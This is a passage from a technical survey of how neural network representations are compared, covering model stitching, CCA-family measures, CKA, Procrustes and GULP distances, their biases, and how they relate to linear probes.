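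The birdsong network classifies spectrograms, which are pictures of sound, into ten species. When it was fed by a network that recognises ten kinds of object in photographs, it classified the photographs more accurately than it classifies birdsong. This happened only at the last join, where the birdsong network contributes almost nothing because training a stitching layer there amounts to training a linear probe on the source, as the previous section explained. The noise result is stronger evidence, because the noise also worked at joins with several of the receiving network's blocks after them.

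### Why clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues attribute these results to clustering. If the source's activations form a separate cluster for each class, the stitching layer only has to send each cluster to a region that the later layers assign to the right label, regardless of which input features produced the clusters.

Suppose the source network represents red, green and blue images with the activations in the second column below. The receiving network labels activations near (4, 0) as the digit 0, those near (0, 4) as 1 and those near (0, 0) as 2. The first map sends (a₁, a₂) to (4 − 4a₂, 4 − 4a₁), and the second sends it to (4a₁ + 4a₂ − 4, 4 − 4a₂).

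| Image | Source activations | First map | Digit | Second map | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | 0 | (0, 4) | 1 |
| Green | (0, 1) | (0, 4) | 1 | (0, 0) | 2 |
| Blue | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 2 | (4, 0) | 0 |

Both maps are affine, and each works perfectly for its own choice of labels. Smith and colleagues did something similar with real digits. They stitched a network to itself but shifted all the labels by one, so that a picture of a 7 had to be classified as an 8. The stitching worked at the later layers, but accuracy fell at the early ones.

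More generally, let c₁ to c_K be the centres of the source's clusters and t₁ to t_K any targets in the receiving layer. An affine map satisfies

$$c_k M + b = t_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

for some M and b whenever the centres are affinely independent. For three centres, this means that they don't lie on one line. Ten centres in a layer of several hundred units will nearly always be independent, so their arrangement places no limit on where the map can send them. A 1-by-1 convolution has less freedom, because it must apply the same map at every position.

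An input that differs from its centre by e lands at t_k + eM. Under the first map, a slightly different red, (1.1, 0), lands at (4, −0.4), still close to its target. If the clusters spread out, more inputs land in the wrong region. Smith and colleagues confirmed this by increasing the noise around each centre. The stitched digit classifier was 99.7% accurate at a noise level of 0.5 and 96.0% at 1.0, below the original network's 98%.

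Clustering can also explain the pattern that Hernandez and colleagues found. Late layers of a classifier tend to gather each class into a cluster, and an affine map into an earlier layer can move each cluster to a position that the remaining layers classify correctly. Early layers have not yet separated the classes, and when their output is fed into a late layer, too few layers remain to separate them.

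The pattern would be reversed if the stitching layer could compute any function. Almudévar and Ortega point out that a network's early layer can always replace a later one if the stitching layer can compute everything in between, but the later layer can't always replace the early one because it may have permanently lost information. Accuracy with an affine stitching layer therefore depends on how easily the classes separate and is a poor measure of how much information two layers share.

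### Inputs that look identical to the source

Athanasiadis and colleagues accept this criticism and propose a remedy. Ordinary stitching tests what they call forward compatibility: whether the receiving network's later layers can use the source's activations. It doesn't test backward compatibility, which requires that inputs producing the same activations in the source also produce similar activations in the receiving network.

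To find such inputs, they start with an image of random noise and adjust its pixels for 200 steps, until the source's activations at the join nearly match those for a real image. If f stands for the source's early layers, x for the real image and x′ for the synthetic one, the condition is

$$\frac{\|f(x') - f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|} \le \rho$$

for a small tolerance ρ. They train the stitching layer on the synthetic images, with the receiving network's own response to each of them as the target. Then they test the stitched network on real images. They call this invariance-aware stitching.

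Suppose the source network recognises cats only by a red pixel that someone has added to every cat photograph. The synthetic counterpart of a cat photograph may then contain only the red pixel and noise. The receiving network, which recognises cats by their appearance, might classify that noise as a frog. The stitching layer then learns to turn the red pixel into frog activations, so the stitched network misclassifies real cat photographs. If both networks relied on appearance, the synthetic image would have to preserve enough of the cat's appearance for the source to recognise it, and the receiving network would be more likely to respond correctly.

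The method can't use hard labels, because a synthetic image keeps the label "cat" however the receiving network responds to it. It works with soft labels, with direct matching and with functional latent alignment, the paper's own objective, which matches activations at several layers at once. If b_l is the receiving network's activation at layer l and b̂_l the stitched network's, functional latent alignment minimises the average over the inputs of

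$$\frac{1}{k-j}\sum_{l=j}^{k-1} \frac{\|\hat b_l - b_l\|}{\|b_l\|}$$

where j is the layer at the join and k the last layer. Dividing by the size of b_l stops layers with large activations from dominating.

The score also measures differences in class probabilities that don't affect accuracy. If the two networks give the classes probabilities p and q, their agreement on an image is p · q divided by the larger of p · p and q · q. It equals 1 when the probabilities are identical. If one network gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, and the other gives "cat" 100%, the agreement is 0.6, even though "cat" is the top class for both.

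Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four sources into the same CIFAR-10 classifier, a ResNet-18: the classifier itself, a copy with a different random start, a self-supervised network, and a network trained on images with a coloured pixel that revealed the class. That last network scored barely above chance on ordinary photographs. Ordinary stitching still gave it high agreement at the deep layers, whether the stitching layer was trained on labels or by direct matching. If a pixel and a kind of object always occur together, their clusters correspond, so direct matching can also align them. With the synthetic images, agreement for this source soon fell to chance as the join moved deeper, and it fell more gradually for sources more like the receiving network.

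Another experiment tested whether a stitching layer can pick up a cue that neither network learned in training. It joined a source network trained on ten ImageNet classes to the CIFAR-10 classifier, using images with added pixels that revealed the class. Ordinary stitching used the pixels under every objective. Training on synthetic images greatly reduced this effect, often to almost nothing.

In 2023, Balogh and Jelasity found by stitching that ordinary networks resemble robust ones, which are trained on images slightly altered to cause mistakes. Invariance-aware stitching also changes this conclusion, because it gave much lower agreement between the two kinds. Agreement was highest between two robust networks.

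A low score remains hard to interpret. The synthetic images may look like noise to a person, and two ordinary networks can respond differently to such images even if they use the same cues in photographs. Agreement also fell somewhat between networks that differed only in their random initialization. The method may therefore underestimate how similar two networks are on realistic inputs.

Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent standard of similarity to check their scores against, and that they tested only image classifiers. No training objective was best for every architecture. In a small vision transformer, stitching layers trained by direct matching relied least on unseen cues. Soft labels generally gave higher agreement in transformers, but stitching layers trained with them relied more on such cues. In a larger transformer, ViT-Base, training with soft labels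 failed even to stitch the network to itself, although leaving the activations unchanged would have worked perfectly.

### Interpreting a successful stitch

A successful stitch tells us about the labels. Almudévar and Ortega prove that, if the later layers make the best possible use of the receiving layer B, a stitching layer of unlimited power can match their loss from the source layer A exactly when

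$$I(Y; B \mid A) = 0$$

This means that A contains all the information about the label Y that B does. The theorem is consistent with the colour experiments. If every digit has its own colour, a layer that represents only the colour contains all the information about the label. Successful stitching is therefore evidence that the source distinguishes the classes on the data used, but not that the two networks recognise them in the same way.

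The untrained-source control from the previous section exposes this problem. Smith and colleagues found that the colour patches also gave 100% accuracy in the greyscale digit classifier when the source network was untrained, so the accuracy was not evidence of what the source had learned.

Success is more informative when the stitching layer is trained without labels or images from the task. Mai and colleagues trained stitching layers from DINOv2 to SigLIP2 on 1.1 million general images, matching only the final features. They then trained a linear probe on the output of the stitched network. On satellite images, the probe was 53.8% accurate, compared with 54.7% when the stitching layer had been trained on satellite images. On animal species, it was 77.5% accurate with the general stitching layer and 77.3% with one trained on animal images. A map that only assigned known clusters to known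 labels could not have worked on these new classes. However, the networks were joined at layer 22 of 24, so the test involves only the last part of SigLIP2.

If a stitched network is more accurate than the receiving network alone, that is weak evidence that the source network has the better representation. Bansal and colleagues interpreted higher accuracy to mean that it does. In Smith and colleagues' experiments, stitching raised the digit network's accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9% when the colour-patch network was the source, and raised the colour-patch network's accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5% when the digit network was the source. By that interpretation, each representation would be better than the other. Stitching the digit network to itself also raised its accuracy, to 99.5%, so some of the gain came from the added layer.

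### Interpreting a failed stitch

Balogh and Jelasity argue that a failure of task-loss matching is still good evidence of dissimilarity, because such matching succeeds so easily. Smith and colleagues are more cautious, since training may have missed a map that works. When they stitched clustered noise into one VGG19 network, an older convolutional design, accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% depending on the random start.

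The type of stitching layer also matters. Mai and colleagues joined DINOv2 to SigLIP2 at layer 2 with a linear stitching layer and reached 26.1% on satellite images. Their usual stitching layer, which has a hidden layer, reached 51.7%. When they joined SigLIP2 to DINOv2 instead, the linear layer reached 50.3% and the usual one 53.8%. The 26.1% result therefore shows at most that a linear map was not enough, because DINOv2's output at layer 2 still contained information that SigLIP2's later layers could use.

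Before concluding that two layers are incompatible, a researcher should check that the same procedure can stitch the receiving network to itself. Smith and colleagues penalised large weights to make the stitching layer less flexible. With a mild penalty, a colour network could still feed a digit network with at least 99.9% accuracy. A penalty strong enough to prevent this at some layers also prevented the colour network from being stitched to itself there, so the failure was not evidence that the networks differed.

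A failure in one direction is more informative if the other direction works. Mai and colleagues found that CLIP, an older model trained on images and captions, worked well as the receiving network for stronger models, but as the source it could not match the stronger models' self-stitched accuracy. They suggest that its early layers discard details that the later layers of a stronger model can't recover. Smith and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why the Stylized ImageNet network failed as a source, since that network is only 56% accurate on its own task. In both cases, the failure may reflect how well the source separates the classes, which a probe could measure without a second network.

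## Similarity measures computed without training

The outcome of a stitching experiment depends partly on how well the stitching layer trained. Closed-form measures avoid this problem because the same formula always gives the same score for the same two activation matrices. These measures differ from one another in how much weight they give to each direction in a layer, so two of them can give results that conflict almost completely for the same pair of layers.

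### Canonical correlation analysis

Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two layers over the same n inputs. X has p units, Y has q, and p is no larger than q. CCA finds a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that correlate as strongly as possible, then further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The calculation has four steps:

1. Centre both matrices by subtracting each column's mean.
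2. Whiten each matrix, which makes its columns uncorrelated and gives each of them length one.
3. Multiply the whitened matrices together to get their cross-covariance, and take its singular values ρ₁ to ρ_p. These are the canonical correlations.
4. Average them.

In symbols, with Y whitened in the same way as X:

$$\tilde X = X(X^\top X)^{-1/2}, \qquad \tilde X^\top \tilde Y = U\,\mathrm{diag}(\rho_1, \dots, \rho_p)\,V^\top, \qquad \text{mean CCA} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \rho_i$$

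Whitening makes the singular values equal to the correlations. For any vectors a and b of length one, X̃a and Ỹb also have length one, so their correlation is aᵀX̃ᵀỸb. The first singular value is the largest value this can take. The second is the largest value for vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. Some researchers average the squared correlations instead.

Multiplying X by an invertible matrix changes the whitened X̃ only by a rotation, which leaves the singular values unchanged. CCA is therefore invariant to all invertible linear transformations and, because of the centring, to constant shifts.

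### Taking variance into account

Mean CCA counts a direction with hardly any variance as much as the dominant one. Four other measures treat them differently.

SVCCA applies CCA only to the strongest directions. Raghu and colleagues first take the singular value decomposition of each layer and keep the fewest directions that together hold 99% of the variance, on the grounds that the rest are mostly noise. If this leaves p′ and q′ directions, the score is

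$$\mathrm{SVCCA} = \frac{1}{\min(p', q')}\sum_{i} \rho_i$$

It ignores rotations and uniform scaling. Other invertible linear transformations can change which directions survive the first step, and with them the score.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but weights their correlations. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, define it as

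$$\mathrm{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j \rangle|$$

where h_i is the i-th weighted sum that CCA finds in X, and x_j is the column for X's j-th unit. The weight α_i is large if h_i accounts for much of what the units of X do. The weights come from X alone, so swapping the layers can change the score. Any invertible linear transformation of Y leaves it unchanged, but even a rotation of X can alter it, because the absolute values depend on the individual units. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring the products and the correlations turns PWCCA into the explained variance of a linear map from Y to X.

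CKA starts from the inputs instead of the units. The matrix XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of inputs' representations, which is a measure of how similar the layer makes them. Linear CKA treats XXᵀ and YYᵀ as two long vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them. This simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

CKA ignores orthogonal transformations and uniform scaling. Its relation to CCA becomes clear if we write each layer in terms of its directions of variance. Let u_i and v_j be the unit vectors for these directions in X and Y, and λ_i and μ_j their variances:

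$$\text{mean squared CCA} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j} \langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i \mu_j \langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

Both add up the overlaps between directions, but CKA multiplies each overlap by the two variances.

The Procrustes distance is the error left by the best orthogonal map between the layers:

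$$\min_Q \|Y - XQ\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

The last term is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. Orthogonal transformations of X or Y don't change the distance, and neither does uniform scaling if we first divide each matrix by its norm. The squared distance then ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for no overlap.

### One example, five scores

Let u, v and w be uncorrelated signals with mean 0 and variance 1. The layers (10u, v) and (10u, w) share their dominant signal, while (u, 10v) and (u, 10w) share only their weaker signal. Both pairs have canonical correlations of 1 and 0, so their mean CCA is 0.5.

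For the first pair, XᵀX and YᵀY both equal n·diag(100, 1), and YᵀX equals n·diag(100, 0). CKA is therefore 100²/(100² + 1²), or about 0.9999. For the second pair, CKA is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001.

| Measure | (10u, v) and (10u, w) | (u, 10v) and (u, 10w) | Weight of a signal ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| SVCCA | 1 | 0 | Only the larger signal counts |
| PWCCA | 0.91 | 0.09 | 10 |
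| Procrustes, squared distance after normalising | 0.02 | 1.98 | 100 |
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

SVCCA's cut-off is abrupt. The signal 10u accounts for 99.01% of its layer's variance, just above the 99% threshold, so SVCCA drops v. If the signal were 9u, it would account for 98.8%, SVCCA would keep v, and the score would fall from 1 to 0.5.

If v and w are noise, CKA gives the more sensible score for the first pair. But if the later layers use only the second unit, a score of 0.9999 is as misleading as a high explained variance would be.

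### When units outnumber inputs

The arithmetical objection from the first section also applies to CCA. After centring, each column of an activation matrix is a vector in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and a layer with at least that many units usually spans the whole space. Any weighted sum of the other layer's units can then be matched exactly by a weighted sum of this layer's units, so all the canonical correlations are 1, whatever the two layers represent.

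Unrelated layers can appear similar well before that limit. If their activations are random, the expected mean squared correlation is q/(n − 1), where q is the width of the wider layer and n is the number of inputs. With 500 units in the wider layer and 1,001 inputs, this is 0.5.

Kornblith and colleagues tested how much this matters. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. They tried to match each layer to its counterpart in another copy, as Balogh and Jelasity later did. They repeated the test on ten transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. The table gives the percentage of correct matches, with the encoders' activations taken from the residual stream. The RBF version of CKA replaces the dot products with a function that falls off with distance, so it gives more weight to which inputs lie close together.

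| Measure | Image classifiers | Translation encoders |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, width 0.4 | 99.1 | 98.1 |

On the image classifiers, CKA was almost perfect. Every version of CCA scored close to chance (11%), except the plain mean, which was nearly always wrong. Kornblith and colleagues tried other cut-offs for SVCCA, but none revealed the order of the layers.

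CCA beat linear CKA on the encoders, though it failed on the image classifiers. The most likely reason is the ratio of inputs to units. The encoder test used 75,804 tokens, far more than a layer has units. The first layers of the classifiers have 16,384 units if every position in every channel counts as a unit, and there were only 50,000 training images, so chance alone would give a mean squared correlation of about 0.33. CCA's failure on the classifiers is therefore weak evidence against using it when inputs far outnumber units.

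CCA also missed a real difference in the encoders, whose attention and feed-forward layers scale their inputs differently. This pattern recurred across the ten networks, and CKA detected it, but CCA ignores such scaling by design. A drawback of RBF CKA is that the user has to choose its width. Its accuracy on the encoders was 98.1% at a width of 0.4 but 76.2% at 0.2.

Kornblith and colleagues also used CKA and found that wider networks learn more similar representations, and that the early layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 resemble each other. Untrained networks were much less similar to the trained ones, so the architecture alone does not explain the resemblance.

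### What these measures found about training

SVCCA's best-known result, described in the first section, is that layers near the input settle first. Raghu and colleagues found this in both a convolutional network and a ResNet, although the very last layers also settled early. This order suggested freezing each layer, so that it stops updating, after a share of the training time that depends on its depth. Doing so saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images.

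SVCCA can also be used to estimate how many directions in a layer are needed to preserve the network's accuracy. In one layer of 512 units, projecting the activations onto the 25 directions that best matched another network's gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping all 512. Keeping 25 randomly chosen units gave much lower accuracy, so the useful directions were spread over many units.

Morcos and colleagues compared a layer during training with its final state and found that many of the canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. They then separated the 100 directions that had settled earliest from the 100 that had settled least. The first group stayed stable for the rest of training, while the second soon became uncorrelated with its earlier state. An average over all directions therefore makes a layer look less settled than the part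 of it that matters, which is why they introduced the projection weights. In a synthetic test with a known shared signal, adding unshared noise lowered the plain average sharply, SVCCA less so, and PWCCA hardly at all.

"Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation" (Morcos et al., 2018) used projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) to compare networks trained on real labels with networks forced to memorise random ones. The early layers were equally similar within both groups. In later layers, networks trained on real labels were more similar to one another, while networks trained on random labels were no more similar to one another than to networks trained on real labels. In recurrent networks trained on text, layers nearer the input settled earlier in training.

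They also found a correlation of −0.96 between PWCCA distance and test accuracy across groups of networks of different widths, and suggested that the distance might predict accuracy without any test data. But wider networks were both more accurate and more alike, so width alone could produce this correlation. The result doesn't show that the distance can identify the more accurate of two equally wide networks.

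Researchers still use these measures in much the same way. In *TGO-II*, Kapil and Upla (2026) tracked a small vision transformer over 100 epochs of training on 100 ImageNet classes, using the same 1,000 validation images throughout. The average similarity between its layers, measured with both CKA and SVCCA, fell quickly at first and then levelled off. Neighbouring layers were still very similar at the end, and layers 4 and 5 were the least similar pair of neighbours. Kapil and Upla interpret the fall as layers specialising. CKA and SVCCA weight directions very differently, so their agreement makes the fall more credible. But the study covers only one model, so the lower similarity between layers 4 and 5 may be peculiar to it.

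### Dominant directions and outliers

Because CKA multiplies variances together, a few directions or even a few inputs can determine the score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens if we copy a layer's representations and move some of them far away. If only one input moves, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

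$$\frac{1}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\|x\|^2}{\text{average of } \|x_i\|^2} \cdot \sqrt{D}, \qquad D = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here x is the moved input's original representation, measured from the mean, and D is the effective number of directions. D equals the number of units if they are uncorrelated and vary equally, and it is smaller if a few directions account for most of the variance.

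With 10,000 inputs, 25 effective directions and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the mean, the limit is 5/9,999, or 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 representations are identical in both layers. But the outlier must lie about 45 times as far from the mean as a typical input to bring CKA down to 0.7, assuming it moves in a direction in which the others do not vary.

Outliers can also raise the score. If the same inputs lie far from the rest in both layers, they dominate both matrices of dot products, and CKA approaches 1 however differently the two layers represent the other inputs. In an example Davari and colleagues cite, studies found CKA scores near 1 between many late layers of very large image classifiers, and Thao Nguyen and colleagues later traced these scores to a few dominant images. An easy check is to remove the most extreme inputs and recompute CKA.

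Studies that cluster or map networks usually need a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so that two layers close to a third can't be far from each other. One minus CKA violates this inequality. The layer (u, v) has a CKA of 0.71 with both (u) and (v), so its distance from each is 0.29, but the distance between (u) and (v) is 1. The unsquared Procrustes distance obeys the inequality.

### Too few inputs

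CKA remains defined when units outnumber inputs, but it becomes biased. For two unrelated layers of random activations with p and q units, a formula given by Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p}{p+n+1} \cdot \frac{q}{q+n+1}}$$

For two layers of 1,000 units, this gives 0.09 with 10,000 inputs, 0.50 with 1,000 and 0.91 with 100. The bias comes from the diagonals of XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which contain each input's dot product with itself. These entries are always positive, so they make the two matrices more similar even if the layers are unrelated. Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonals and adjusts the centring to match. It ranges from −1 to 1 and averages about zero for unrelated layers.

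Murphy and colleagues tested ordinary and debiased CKA by comparing two image classifiers with recordings of people's brain activity as they looked at the same images. Ordinary CKA increased with layer depth, but it hardly changed when the recordings were shuffled so that they no longer matched the images. The increase could therefore easily be mistaken for a finding about the brain. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled recordings. For the unshuffled recordings, it was slightly positive for brain scans (fMRI) and about zero for magnetic recordings (MEG).

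The same problem affects language models. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports debiased CKA because adding random noise to the representations increased ordinary CKA.

Debiasing corrects the score for one pair of layers, but many studies compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. The more pairs there are, the higher the best one will be by luck. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that covers both problems and works for any measure:

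1. Shuffle the inputs of one network, in the same way for all its layers, and repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of the best pair.
2. Do this 200 times, and find the threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed.
3. Convert the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s is below τ.

If the best pair scores 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the corrected score is 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues used this correction to test the claim that networks trained on different kinds of data develop more similar representations as they become more capable. They compared language models with vision transformers on 1,024 pairs of images and captions, with up to eight times as many units as inputs. The correction reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with the vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For the Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from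 0.89 to 0.39. It stayed near 0.85 for a measure that counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours two layers share. Two unrelated layers share only about 1% of these neighbours by chance, however wide they are, so there was little to correct. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the networks become more similar in which inputs they place close together, but that there is little evidence that their overall geometry converges.

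### Too few units

Recording only some of a layer's units, by contrast, lowers the score. Neuroscientists can't avoid this because they can record only a small part of a brain region. Researchers who keep a random subset of a very wide layer's units to save memory face the same problem.

Suppose a layer's variance is spread evenly over 25 directions and we record 26 random combinations of its units. The CKA between this recording and the full layer is only about 0.7, even though both come from the same layer. In *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) attribute the loss to small samples reproducing the strongest directions of variance fairly well but mixing the weaker ones together, so that they no longer match their counterparts in the full layer.

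This error can reverse a ranking. In a simulation with 200 inputs, Kang and colleagues built one model that matched a simulated brain on its three strongest directions and another that matched it on the next three. The second model had the higher SVCCA similarity to the full brain, but the first scored higher when only 30 neurons were sampled, because the small sample blurred the directions that the second model matched.

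Their correction estimates how quickly the variance falls off from one direction to the next, calculates how much blurring to expect, and uses this to infer the score for the full population. When they compared about 20 neurons sampled from a simulated population with an identical population, the corrected score was close to the true value of 1. They also applied the correction to recordings from a monkey's visual cortex, keeping 20 of 103 neurons, and the corrected scores were consistently higher than the raw ones. The method assumes that the variance follows a power law, so it may over- or undercorrect for a layer whose variance falls off differently.

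## How similarity scores relate to what probes can decode

CCA and CKA use no labels, but one can derive both scores by fitting linear probes to two layers and comparing the results.

For CCA, the link is ordinary regression. Whiten the narrower layer X, then use each of its p columns as the target of a linear regression from the other layer, Y. If a is one of these columns and Ỹ is the whitened Y, the regression explains a share ‖Ỹᵀa‖² of the variance in a. The average over all the columns is

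$$\frac{1}{p}\,\|\tilde Y^\top \tilde X\|_F^2 = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2$$

which is the mean squared canonical correlation. In the earlier example of (10u, v) and (10u, w), where u, v and w are uncorrelated signals, whitening reduces the first layer to u and v. The second layer explains all of u and none of v, so the score is 0.5.

### Average agreement between probes

These regressions predict one layer's own activations, whereas a probe usually predicts an outside label. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, allow any numerical targets. They put one target per input into a vector z and choose the probe's weights w to maximise

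$$\frac{1}{n}\,z^\top X w - \frac{1}{2}\,w^\top G\, w$$

The first term rewards outputs that line up with the targets, and the second is a penalty that depends on the choice of the matrix G. The best weights are w = G⁻¹Xᵀz/n.

The simplest choice, with G as the identity matrix, leads to CKA:

1. Each unit's weight is its covariance with the target, so the probe on X outputs XXᵀz/n. The same kind of probe on Y outputs YYᵀz/n.
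2. The dot product of the two outputs measures how far the probes agree. It equals zᵀMz/n², where M = XXᵀYYᵀ. Written out, this is the sum of M_ij z_i z_j over all pairs of inputs, divided by n².
3. Now average over many tasks. If the targets have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated between inputs, z_i z_j averages 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. Only the diagonal of M remains, and its sum is ‖YᵀX‖_F².
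4. Divide by the geometric mean of each layer's average agreement with itself. The factors of n² cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F} = \mathrm{CKA}$$

Other choices of G give other measures. In the table, C stands for the layer's covariance matrix, XᵀX/n.

| Measure | G | Type of probe | Quantity averaged over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Identity | Penalty on the weights only | Agreement, scaled to at most 1 |
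| Mean squared CCA, equal widths | C | Ordinary least squares | Agreement, scaled to at most 1 |
| Squared GULP distance | C + λ · identity | Ridge regression | Squared difference |

CKA favours strong directions because its probes are, apart from scale, the ones ridge regression produces when the penalty is very large. These probes give ten times the weight to a signal that is ten times as strong. Since the signal itself is also ten times as large, it contributes a hundred times as much to each probe's output. Multiplying two such outputs gives the factor of 10,000 found earlier.

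The derivation also explains why CCA fails when both layers have more units than there are inputs. Least squares then usually fits any centred targets perfectly, so the two probes agree on every task.

### What the average leaves out

The result assumes that the columns of X and Y have mean zero, that the probes are linear regressions, and that the probes' outputs are compared on the inputs used to fit them. Because of the last assumption, CKA and CCA don't measure how well a probe generalises to new inputs. Harvey and colleagues leave classifiers, which most probing studies use, to future work.

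The least realistic assumption is that a task's targets are uncorrelated across inputs. Under this assumption, two nearly identical photographs of a cat are no more likely to have similar targets than a photograph of a cat and one of a lorry. In real tasks, similar inputs usually have similar labels. The derivation can account for this by weighting each pair of inputs by how strongly their targets correlate, but standard CKA and CCA don't.

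Even when the tasks are realistic, an average over them can hide a difference between layers on the one task that matters. Suppose two layers each have 100 uncorrelated units of equal variance, and 99 of those units are the same in both. CKA and mean squared CCA are then both 0.99. Suppose also that the label is the sign of the first layer's remaining unit, and that the second layer has an independent signal in place of that unit. A linear probe can predict the label perfectly from the first layer but no better than chance from the second. If the layers instead share only the unit that determines the label, a linear probe can predict it perfectly from either layer, but both similarity scores are 0.01.

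A high similarity score also doesn't mean that probes can decode a label accurately, since two identical layers have a CKA of 1 even if no probe can decode the label from either.

To test a hypothesis about a specific task, Harvey and colleagues suggest calculating the agreement for that task's targets instead of the average across tasks. They also give formulas for the tasks with the highest and lowest agreement. The lowest is hard to interpret because some targets may be impossible to decode from either layer, which makes both outputs zero.

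### Bounding the difference between probes

Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *GULP*, wanted a distance that limits how far two probes' predictions can differ on any task. They first centre each layer and scale it so that its representations have an average squared length of 1. With a ridge penalty λ, the probe on X outputs K_X z, where

$$K_X = \frac{1}{n}\,X\,(C + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top, \qquad d_\lambda(X,Y) = \|K_X - K_Y\|_F$$

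and K_Y is the same for the other layer. If the targets have a mean square of at most 1, the root-mean-square difference between the two probes' predictions is at most d_λ.

This formula is an upper bound on GULP, which Boix-Adserà and colleagues define as the largest difference over all tasks. They present the two as equal, but in their proof they pick the worst task separately for each input. In the example below, the largest difference on any single task is the tabulated distance divided by √2.

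| Ridge penalty λ | GULP, (10u, v) and (10u, w) | GULP, (u, 10v) and (u, 10w) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.70 |

When the penalty λ is zero, GULP is a rescaled form of CCA and gives the same distance whether the missing signal is weak or strong. When λ is large, GULP behaves more like CKA, and losing the weak signal barely changes the distance. For any λ above zero, the distance is zero only if a rotation or reflection turns one scaled layer into the other. GULP also satisfies the triangle inequality.

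To test the GULP distance, Boix-Adserà and colleagues compared 37 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They gave 5,000 images random numerical labels, trained a ridge probe on each network to predict them, and measured how much the probes' predictions differed on 3,000 other images. At every ridge penalty they used, GULP with the same penalty predicted these differences better than CKA, CCA or PWCCA. This confirms that the formula works on new images, but the random labels match the assumption behind it. In preliminary experiments with logistic regression instead of linear regression, GULP did not predict the differences.

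The Procrustes distance gives a related guarantee. Let P be the distance between two centred layers, each scaled to have a total variance of 1, and let E be the average squared difference between the outputs of CKA-type probes on these layers, summed over the inputs. Harvey and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{P^4}{R} \le E \le \frac{4P^2 - P^4}{R}$$

where R is the effective number of directions in which the layers' tables of similarities between inputs differ. A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees that the probes' outputs are similar on average. A large one guarantees much less. If P² is 1, half its maximum, E lies between 0.5 and 1.5 when R is 2, but between 0.02 and 0.06 when R is 50.

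### Similar behaviour without similar layers

All these results concern what a trained probe could decode, which may differ from what the network itself computes. *Not all solutions are created equal* shows this difference in linear networks with one hidden layer. The output weights can undo invertible changes to the hidden layer, and they can also cancel extra input directions that the layer carries. The hidden representations can therefore vary so much that the researchers could arrange them in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's output on the training data.

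They then let the weights drift at random among solutions that fit the training data equally well. A linear probe trained at the start soon became inaccurate. A newly trained one would still work, since the network's output weights are such a probe. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, correlates two layers' tables of similarities between inputs. Its scores fluctuated unpredictably during the drift.

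The scores were stable only for solutions that keep the weights, or the hidden activations and output weights, as small as possible. In those solutions, the task and its training data fix the hidden layer up to a rotation or reflection. Noise in the weights favours solutions with small activations and output weights, but a network can generalise well or resist noise in its inputs without this kind of hidden layer. Similarity scores may therefore reflect a network's function more closely when training favours small weights. The proof covers only linear networks, though the researchers also rearranged the hidden layer of a ReLU digit classifier without changing its predicted labels on the training set.

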